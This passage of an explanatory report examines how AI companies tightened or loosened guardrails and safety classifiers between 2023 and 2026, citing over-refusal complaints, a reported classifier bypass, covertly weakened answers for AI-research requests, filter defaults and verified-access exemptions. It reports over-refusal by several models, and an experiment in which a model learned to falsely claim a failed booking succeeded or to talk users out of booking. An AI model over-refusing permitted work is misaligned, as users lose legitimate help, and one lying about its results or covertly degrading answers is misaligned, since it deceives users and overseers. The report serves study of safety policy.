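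In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, although its scores on public safety tests improved. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better, but it sometimes produced a subtler problem. In a scenario where a booking tool failed, the model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, and to talk users out of booking when trained with it.

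A company can also correct the reactions before it trains on them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built two reward models from 186,000 examples of user feedback in real conversations. They used an AI model to find cases where a user had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. In a test where the right choice was to refuse a sensitive request, the smaller model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the corrections.

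This result is encouraging because Meta's filtering had barely helped. It suggests that a small number of unfair complaints can do a lot of damage. Correct refusals are probably so rare in the data that a few hundred labels determine how the reward model treats them. But the corrections also made the model stricter with harmless requests. It scored the helpful answer higher on 72% of them, down from 97% without the corrections, so at least part of the gain came from moving the threshold for refusal.

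## Over-refusal complaints and what companies changed

Peng and colleagues corrected unfair complaints before a model could learn from them, and users would not have noticed. Public complaints leave a clearer record of what a company changed afterwards and why, and chatbot makers have faced several waves of them since 2023.

### Llama 2, Claude 2.1 and Gemini

Meta released Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, in July 2023. Users soon posted examples of it refusing harmless requests because of one alarming word. Meta had already reported in its paper on the model that Llama 2 refused some innocent questions containing words like "bomb" or "crack", and that such refusals became more common as the company added safety training. When Meta announced Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that changes to the later stages of training had substantially reduced false refusals.

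Anthropic received similar complaints about Claude 2.1, which it released in November 2023. When it announced Claude 3 the following March, the company acknowledged that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily, which it attributed to their poor understanding of context. The Claude 3 technical report charted how often the models refused both toxic and harmless prompts, so readers could check whether a drop in unnecessary refusals had come with a drop in refusals of toxic prompts.

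In February 2024, users complained that Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the image generator to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. He added that the model had, over time, become "way more cautious than we intended" and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. The complaints eventually exposed this drift towards strictness. Google immediately became stricter still and stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people. It began to restore the feature in late August, starting with paying subscribers.

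### OpenAI in 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI removed some of the orange notices that told ChatGPT users their messages might break its rules. Nick Turley, who ran the product, said people should be able to use ChatGPT as they saw fit within the law, provided they didn't harm themselves or others. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that removing the notices did not affect the model's answers. If so, the company had removed warnings that people could already ignore, much as a hospital might turn off a pop-up alert, without changing the model's refusals.

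A month later OpenAI relaxed its rules for generated images. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise focus on real-world harm. Jang argued that people easily imagine the worst use of a new feature but struggle to notice the everyday benefits that a refusal prevents. This fairly challenges the idea that false alarms are always the visible error. Users who never try a request, or give up after one refusal, don't show up in the complaints.

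The next change tightened the guardrails. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. On 2 September OpenAI said it would start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to its slower reasoning models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. By the end of the month subscribers were complaining that ChatGPT had moved their emotional conversations away from GPT-4o, the model they had chosen, without telling them. Turley replied that the system decided whether to switch models message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

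Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 14 October that the company would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said the company could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had mitigated the serious issues and had new tools. He also promised that verified adults would be able to get erotica from December.

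Altman's post gave no evidence that OpenAI had mitigated the problems, but the company published some two weeks later. In its tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. These figures are useful because they measure bad answers and not just complaints, although they describe the model before OpenAI relaxed anything. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, argued in the New York Times that people deserved more than the company's word. He wanted OpenAI to report regularly on how it was handling mental-health problems so that outsiders could see whether things were improving.

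### Claude Fable 5 starts out strict

Anthropic's changes to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 are much better documented. The company released the model on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer guardrails, open only to approved organisations. Separate classifiers screened Fable 5's traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. If a classifier triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers to be stricter than ideal, and that on average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

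Anthropic set the widest margin for biology, sending most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. On earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It now doubted that this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research and the new model could do more real scientific work. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it beat specialised protein models without having been trained for the task.

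Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. The model's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with it, explains that the company prioritized the classifiers' coverage and resistance to attack and left their precision for later. According to Anthropic, waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. The company therefore planned to loosen these guardrails before anyone had complained about them, so the complaints were not the only cause of the changes that followed.

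Complaints came immediately. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, threat detection and basic forensics. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the guardrails "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

In July Anthropic published the rules behind the cybersecurity classifier, which sort requests into four categories:

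| Category | Example | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, incident response | Allow |

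"Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Incident response is on the benign list, so by Anthropic's own rules Lee was describing false alarms, which a better classifier would fix. Anthropic meant to block the work of professionals who test networks by breaking into them, so they would need the company to change its rules or make an exception.

### Hidden limits become visible

When a classifier in the original release detected work on building cutting-edge AI models, Fable 5 answered the request itself instead of handing it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic weakened these answers without telling the user, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. The company disclosed this guardrail in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the original text, which Willison quoted.

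The backlash began within hours, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies had hyped safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else.

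By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the guardrail visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests about cybersecurity and biology did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for the secrecy. Anthropic said that a visible guardrail has to withstand people probing it to learn what triggers it, so a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The company now called this the wrong trade-off, and a spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

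Here, complaints led a company to accept more false alarms. That doesn't fit well with the idea that user pressure loosens guardrails, although many of these users objected more to secrecy than to blocking. Users also couldn't report false alarms until the notices appeared, because someone who received a weakened answer had no way to know that a classifier had been triggered.

Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals. Anthropic did not do so, and its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, updated since September, still lists a narrow set of AI-development tasks among those that trigger a fallback.

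### One report of a bypass

After learning that the Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity guardrails, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the launch. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the stricter classifier.

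Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It said the researchers had obtained routine defensive work that fell inside the safety margin, and it found that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. If that is right, the margin worked as intended, because the bypass did not reach anything the guardrail was mainly meant to stop. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this interpretation. It says that government researchers who tested the old and new guardrails agreed that both were extremely strong, but the export controls suggest that other officials were more concerned.

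The episode shows how much a single miss can matter when someone with power hears about it. Under the formula for reported errors, a guardrail becomes too strict if its owner hears about misses more readily than about false alarms. In June, one report of a bypass led to every user losing access to the product for nearly three weeks, and the company then knowingly accepted more false alarms to prevent a repeat. It also set up a programme for security researchers to report further bypasses, and planned a team to monitor such reports around the clock. These measures should make the feedback less one-sided, at least for bypasses that researchers look for on purpose.

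### What the biology update changed

Over the following weeks Anthropic rebuilt the biology classifier. It first revised the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the draft. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. On 7 August it announced the resulting 85% drop in biology-related fallbacks.

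Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain symptoms or help with biology coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then the newer Opus 5, so Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users had seen sessions stop partway through a task and that the over-blocking had become a running joke. Even after the update, one observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

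Constantin called the change a loosening and Anthropic emphasised precision, and both descriptions are accurate. At launch the classifier blocked almost everything to do with biology, so it mainly had to recognise the subject. The new one has to distinguish a question about a patient's infection from a question about making a pathogen more dangerous, which is much harder. It probably does discriminate better within biology, because the old version made almost no distinctions there. But Anthropic also moved the boundary. Its diagram shows the new boundary further towards the dangerous end, with a thinner band of harmless requests on the blocked side.

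Since August, the classifier can miss a dangerous request disguised as a health question, which could hardly happen before. In June, such a request would usually have triggered a fallback simply for being about biology, but now the classifier has to detect the disguise. Anthropic itself warns that sophisticated groups know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

A disguised request would still have to get past Fable 5's trained refusals and the narrower classifier for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic uses on all its recent leading models. This is some reassurance, but in June Anthropic had justified the broad classifier by saying it was no longer sure the narrow one was enough.

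Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for the biology classifier before or after the update, and nobody can work out the misses from the 85%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old classifier caused 100,000 fallbacks a month, 20 of them for truly dangerous requests, and that the new one causes 15,000:

- if the new classifier still catches all 20, fallbacks have fallen by 85%
- if it catches only 10 of them, fallbacks have fallen to 14,990, which is also 85%

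Because dangerous requests are so rare, a drop in fallbacks almost entirely reflects fewer false alarms. To show that its new classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, a company would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful requests and publish both scores. Anthropic may well have run that comparison, since it says it verified the new classifier.

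The help page also hints that false alarms fell. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its guardrails, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model begins to answer. It does this only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, which now include biology. But the comparison depends on what the company counts as a mistake. If a virologist's legitimate question triggers a fallback, the block is deliberate and may not count as one.

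### Fable 5.1 and the line around cybersecurity

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and told users to expect fewer interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The 85% is probably the August improvement announced again, because Fable 5.1 has the same biology guardrails as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model.

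Anthropic did change its cybersecurity guardrails. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code, the text that programmers write, for security flaws. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the finished files that run on a computer. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the finished program. In July, its rules had classified searching for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find as high-risk. The new rule depends on what kind of file the user has, so it appears to allow some searches that the old one was meant to stop.

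The classifier also seems to have improved. It blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifier did, even though Anthropic had chosen a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. A classifier can raise fewer false alarms without a narrower margin if it gets better at recognising harmless work or if the rules count fewer things as harmful, and both happened here.

Anthropic published a measure of misses for cybersecurity, though not for biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on a test of how many harmful examples they flagged. This is good news, but a perfect score can't show whether a system has become slightly worse at harder cases. The score also depends on what the rules classify as harmful. If a company moves a type of request from the blocked list to the allowed list, letting it through no longer counts as a miss, so the guardrail can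 become more permissive while its score stays perfect.

Attack tests avoid the first limit, and their results were also reassuring. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 was about as hard for an automated attacker to break as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, sent more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. These results suggest that Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity guardrails without noticeably weakening their protection against what it still bans.

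The evidence on biology is less reassuring. Anthropic tested the underlying model, without the classifiers or the standing instructions it receives in Anthropic's chat product, in long conversations where a simulated user steered it towards harm. It did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about biological weapons. The standing instructions helped close the gap, and the company says its other safeguards did too. Still, within a month Anthropic had narrowed a biology classifier and released a model that performed somewhat worse in that area without added safeguards. This resembles the overlapping decisions that worried Rasmussen, though Anthropic measured the second change and published the result.

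By then, Anthropic was clearly under commercial pressure. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Many observers expected Anthropic to file to go public that month.

Anthropic has kept its approach despite that pressure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* expected the company to work on false alarms while keeping its aggressive filtering, and so far this has been right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) says the latest Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology guardrails, and directs professionals who need more than Fable allows to apply for access to Mythos.

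### Complaints about Gemini in August 2026

While Anthropic was loosening its biology guardrail, some users of Google's Gemini app complained that its filters had become stricter. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) traces the complaints to an update from around 26 August. Users said the app now blocked fiction that mentioned blood or injury. One reported that it had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's average rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

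This evidence is thin. The AI Downside is a small site that names no author, and it relies on forum posts, app reviews and a figure from an app-tracking company. It dates one important forum post to 9 August in one place and 9 September in another, and the later date is a day after the article's own. People who review an app just after a bad experience aren't typical users, and something else in the update could have annoyed them. The release notes the site quotes mention only "the latest advances from our models", so they don't show whether the filters changed.

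The disputed post still shows that users sometimes report misses as well as over-blocking. Its writer had run 26 tests and argued that Gemini blocked harmless character descriptions while letting explicit images through. The writer included the misses because they helped to show that the blocking was arbitrary. If the account is accurate, a lower threshold can't be the whole explanation. Gemini may use different filters for text and images.

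In 2024 Google explained within days what had gone wrong with Gemini's pictures. Without a similar explanation for 2026, it is impossible to tell whether Google tightened a rule on purpose, introduced a fault or made some other change to the model that had a side effect on refusals.

### The argument over precision

AI companies usually say that these changes make their guardrails more precise, and that imprecise guardrails also do harm. They rarely defend the changes as accepting more risk. Anthropic expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come in biology and medicine, and blocking a doctor's question delays those benefits. On cybersecurity, it argues that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and that there is little point in blocking what other available models can already do.

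The last argument is reasonable for one company but riskier if the whole industry adopts it. If each company measures danger by what its competitors' models will do, any company that loosens its guardrails gives the others a reason to do the same. Anthropic's rule includes a check on this, because the company still aimed to block the discovery of flaws that no other widely available model could find, at least until it relaxed the rule for source code.

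Lee and Lambert wanted fewer restrictions on legitimate work. Adler accepted that OpenAI might be right to relax its rules but wanted proof that it had fixed the problems that had prompted them. The US government went further and acted on a single bypass that the company insisted was harmless.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a request's wording is enough to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. It usually is for everyday health questions, so a better classifier can cut false alarms with little downside. In professional virology, a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer may need the same procedure, so the wording often isn't enough. Anthropic roughly followed this distinction in August, when it loosened restrictions on everyday health questions but kept blocking dual-use research, which it plans to offer through programmes that check who the user is. The cases in between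 are harder to judge from outside. According to the help page, "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries may fall back, which implies that Fable answers some of them.

The guardrails missed some misuse during these months, even if the summer seemed quiet. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after replying. Anthropic has used it since June, and it has uncovered large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified.

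### What prompted each change

The changes differ in what seems to have set them off:

| Date | Change | Direction | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google suspends Gemini's pictures of people | Stricter | Users |
| March–April 2024 | Claude 3 and Llama 3 refuse fewer harmless requests | Looser, more accurate or both | Users |
| February 2025 | OpenAI removes some ChatGPT warnings | Fewer warnings, same answers | Users |
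| September 2025 | OpenAI reroutes sensitive chats | Stricter | Incident |
| October 2025 | OpenAI announces looser mental-health restrictions | Looser | Users |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 launches with wide safety margins | Stricter | Company's own tests |
| June 2026 | Anthropic makes its hidden limits visible | More false alarms expected | Users |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | Stricter | Government, after a reported bypass |
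| August 2026 | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology classifier | Looser and more accurate | Company's plan and users |
| August 2026 | Gemini app reportedly blocks more | Stricter | Unknown |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 allows searches for flaws in source code | Looser and more accurate | Company's plan and users |

Some of these labels are judgement calls, particularly where a company had promised a change before users demanded it, but the pattern is fairly clear. Users had complained before every loosening in the table, and no loosening followed an incident. When complaints led a company to tighten a guardrail, as with Gemini's pictures and Anthropic's hidden limits, they were at least partly about something other than blocking. Most of the other tightening came from a death, a government order or a company's own tests, all of which alert the company to misses or the risk of them.

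One-sided feedback would produce this sequence, but a company that deliberately started out too strict would produce much the same one. The list also leaves out the changes most relevant to threshold erosion, which happens through small adjustments that a company has no reason to publicise. Apart from the Gemini app update, all the listed changes were large enough for a company to announce or explain.

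Long and Evans found that security rules were fixed for false alarms faster than they were extended to catch new attacks. Anthropic's timing was the reverse. It tightened its cybersecurity classifier within 19 days of the government's order but took 59 days from the launch to narrow the biology one. Its product was offline, so it had a strong reason to deal with a miss quickly. The slower biology update is also mild evidence that Anthropic did more than raise a threshold, which would have taken an afternoon.

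## Settings, exemptions and flags left unanswered

A flag can also lose its effect without any change to the classifier that raises it, and a test of the classifier would not detect this. Businesses that build on a company's model can turn its filters down or off, the company can exempt trusted users, and a reviewer who reads a flag can decide not to act on it.

### Filters that customers can switch off

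Businesses usually use a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. The seller filters this traffic and lets each business adjust the filters.

Google's *Safety settings* lists the options for its Gemini models as of October 2026. Customers can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the filters. Google rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. For each category, the customer can block content rated low or above, medium or above, or only high, or turn the filter off. The filters are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models.

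In July 2024, Google blocked content rated medium or high by default. By November 2025, it had stopped blocking by default in most categories on its newer stable models. Google justifies the current default by citing the models' "inherent safety", meaning that the models themselves should refuse most harmful requests. If they do, the change may have let through little additional harmful content. But an app on the default settings now relies only on the models' trained refusals in these categories, whereas it used to have a classifier as well. Customers can't turn off Google's built-in protections against the worst harms, which include child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

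Switching a filter off also removes the evidence of what it would have caught. The "off" setting returns no scores, according to *Safety and content filters*, Google's documentation for Cloud customers. Another setting blocks nothing but still returns scores, so a customer could count how often a filter would have fired. Google doesn't offer that setting to everyone. One code sample in the same document still labels the old medium threshold as the default, so a developer who trusts it could believe a filter is running when it isn't.

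The Gemini API blocks content according to how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes worse violence. A customer who turns the filter down to block only high-probability content, hoping to reduce false alarms, could therefore block the first sentence and allow the second. Google Cloud's API uses both probability and severity by default.

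Microsoft changed one of its defaults in the opposite direction on Azure, the cloud service that sells access to OpenAI's models. In May 2024, Azure blocked medium- and high-severity content by default, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Customers could choose to block only high-severity content, but they needed approval to turn a filter off. Azure's jailbreak detector was off by default in November 2024. By February 2025, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* listed it as on by default.

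| Filter | Date | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, adjustable categories | July 2024 | Blocks medium and high probability |
| Gemini, newer stable models | November 2025 | Blocks nothing in most categories |
| Gemini 2.5 and later | October 2026 | Off |
| Azure, harmful content | May 2024 | Blocks medium and high severity |
| Azure, jailbreak detector | November 2024 | Off |
| Azure, jailbreak detector | February 2025 | On |

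In December 2025, Microsoft still had the detector on by default and required approval to switch off the main filters. Only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft wasn't accepting new ones.

Customers who complain may still get advice on loosening. In a 2026 thread on Microsoft's Q&A support forum, a user reported that Azure was blocking harmless prompts. One reply suggested trying an older model, creating a filter with the "lowest threshold" to isolate the fault, and applying for modified filtering. It also asked for the blocked prompts so that somebody could investigate. This is sensible advice for finding a fault, but someone must remember to turn the filter back up afterwards. The placeholder exclusion in the shadow-copy rule stayed for years because nobody replaced it.

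### How verified users get looser safeguards

Companies can also loosen a guardrail only for people who prove who they are and what they do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since 6 October 2026:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
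| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals must provide a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. They must also provide evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or an edited report from an earlier test. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government.

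The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the usual classifiers still apply when a verified tester asks about biological viruses. All three levels prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue level covers defensive work and is open to adults and organisations. Its Red level covers more advanced testing and is normally open only to organisations. Approved users still get the usual refusals until someone switches Daybreak on for a request. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but need Red for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber model requires a separate approval on top of Red.

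Both companies also have programmes for biologists. Anthropic offers verified life scientists more permissive biology safeguards on several models, and developed its access programme for the field with the US government. OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers.

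### Do exemptions protect the general threshold?

The people with the strongest complaints about a guardrail are often professionals whose work resembles an attack. If a company can exempt them, it has less reason to loosen the guardrail for everyone else. Anthropic took this approach to professional virology when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) made the same connection, announcing stronger basic safeguards for all users together with a pilot for verified defenders.

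Knowing who is asking can also make the decision more accurate. In the earlier example, where a miss cost 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the best rule was to flag any request with at least a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a request for working attack code is harmful:

- 1 time in 100 (1%) when it comes from the general public
- 1 time in 10,000 (0.01%) when it comes from a verified tester

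The guardrail should flag the first and allow the second, although the wording and the threshold are the same. The exemption would stop making sense if roughly one in 1,000 of the verified group's requests became harmful, for example because thieves took over some accounts. This risk is a good reason for Anthropic's login rules. Defense members, for instance, must replace the keys that connect their software to the model at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they need phishing-resistant logins.

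The argument against exemptions is that they may accumulate, as exclusions do in security rules. OpenAI announced its pilot on 5 February 2026. By 14 April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic's programme had a single level for Opus and Sonnet models until October, but it now also covers Mythos and, at the top level, research into the most dangerous techniques.

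The limits may have changed too. Anthropic listed ransomware code and mass data theft in an earlier version of its rules as uses that no applicant could unlock through the programme. Neither appears by name in the current list of activities prohibited at every level. That list isn't exhaustive, and its ban on extortion covers the usual purpose of ransomware, so only the wording may have changed.

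Some exemptions also reach people who don't need them. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work. The programme's rules give no expiry date for approvals, a weakness they share with the exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U counted.

A bigger concern is that customers can combine exemptions. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept business customers' exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days since June 2026 to support its safety work. Some business customers can get an exemption for internal use, although Anthropic says its real-time classifiers still apply to them. Customers with this exemption can also join the cybersecurity programme without data retention, so they get looser classifiers while Anthropic has fewer records to check for misuse.

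On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, only customers with a retention exemption can currently qualify for the cybersecurity programme. The programme normally requires human review of automated flags, which Bedrock doesn't yet support. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data on systems they control, which could restore some of what the exemption removes.

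These programmes are still easier to control than exclusions in a public rule. The company knows who holds each exemption, can cap the number of users and can end an exemption without changing the guardrail for anyone else. OpenAI also gives its Blue members less on its newest models, whereas a simple ratchet would give them more. The main uncertainty is whether companies remove exemptions as readily as they grant them. Establishing that would require a count of approvals and withdrawals.

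### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

Even when a person reviews a flag, the response can be too weak. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. The company tells the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people.

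In June 2025, this system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar in British Columbia, Canada, for "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026). OpenAI banned the account and considered alerting the police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself.

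O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time in a chat. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria.

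The letter dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so it probably began before the attack. If so, OpenAI already had a better rule while the banned account was in its records. The letter doesn't mention any plan to re-examine accounts that reviewers had closed under the old rule, and the new criteria can't help with those cases unless someone reopens them.

The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar out. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching returning offenders had missed. The company promised to improve that system and to periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

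Families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have sued OpenAI in California. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The province also alleges that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. That claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

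Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI did not alert the police, DW reported. In court, the company denies that it had a legal duty to do so. In November 2026 it asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. The plaintiffs compare OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California must protect people whom a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist.

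More evidence may soon be public. In early December the judge ordered the release of the chat records with most of the redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The records should help show what reviewers could have seen, but not why OpenAI decided as it did. Separately, OpenAI is fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

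### The flagged messages in the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected the danger to their son, but that no safeguard ended his conversations or alerted them. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025, when he died.

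If these figures are right, a more sensitive classifier would have made little difference, because the system already had hundreds of flags and did not act on them.

In October 2025 the family added an allegation that OpenAI had weakened its rules. They say OpenAI's 2022 guidelines instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, while its May 2024 guidelines instructed it not to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025, according to the family, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead instructed the model to take care in risky situations. The family argues that OpenAI wanted to keep people using the product. There is also a protective reason to let the model discuss self-harm, since a distressed person who is refused may have nobody else to talk to.

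OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the court. It said that Raine had misused ChatGPT and got around its protections, that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of serious risk long before he used it. No court had yet tested either side's account.

### Fatigue, policy, cost and privacy

Little of this looks like alarm fatigue. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say the reviewers took the flag seriously and their leaders decided against calling the police. OpenAI says staff compared the case with a threshold and found it fell short. Either way, a fresh and attentive reviewer would probably not have changed the outcome. Google's defaults and the programmes for verified users are deliberate policies too. Fatigue is a better explanation when users approve an agent's actions out of habit.

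Cost could produce similar results without anyone becoming tired. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Suppose its systems flagged one user in 10,000 each week and a reviewer needed five minutes for each (both figures are invented):

- flagged users: 900 million ÷ 10,000 = 90,000 a week
- review time: 90,000 × 5 minutes = 7,500 hours
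- full-time reviewers, at 40 hours a week: about 190

A company that employed only 50 reviewers would have to leave most of these flags unread or raise the score a flag needs before a person looks at it. It could also hurry its reviewers, but then saving money on staff would start to cause fatigue.

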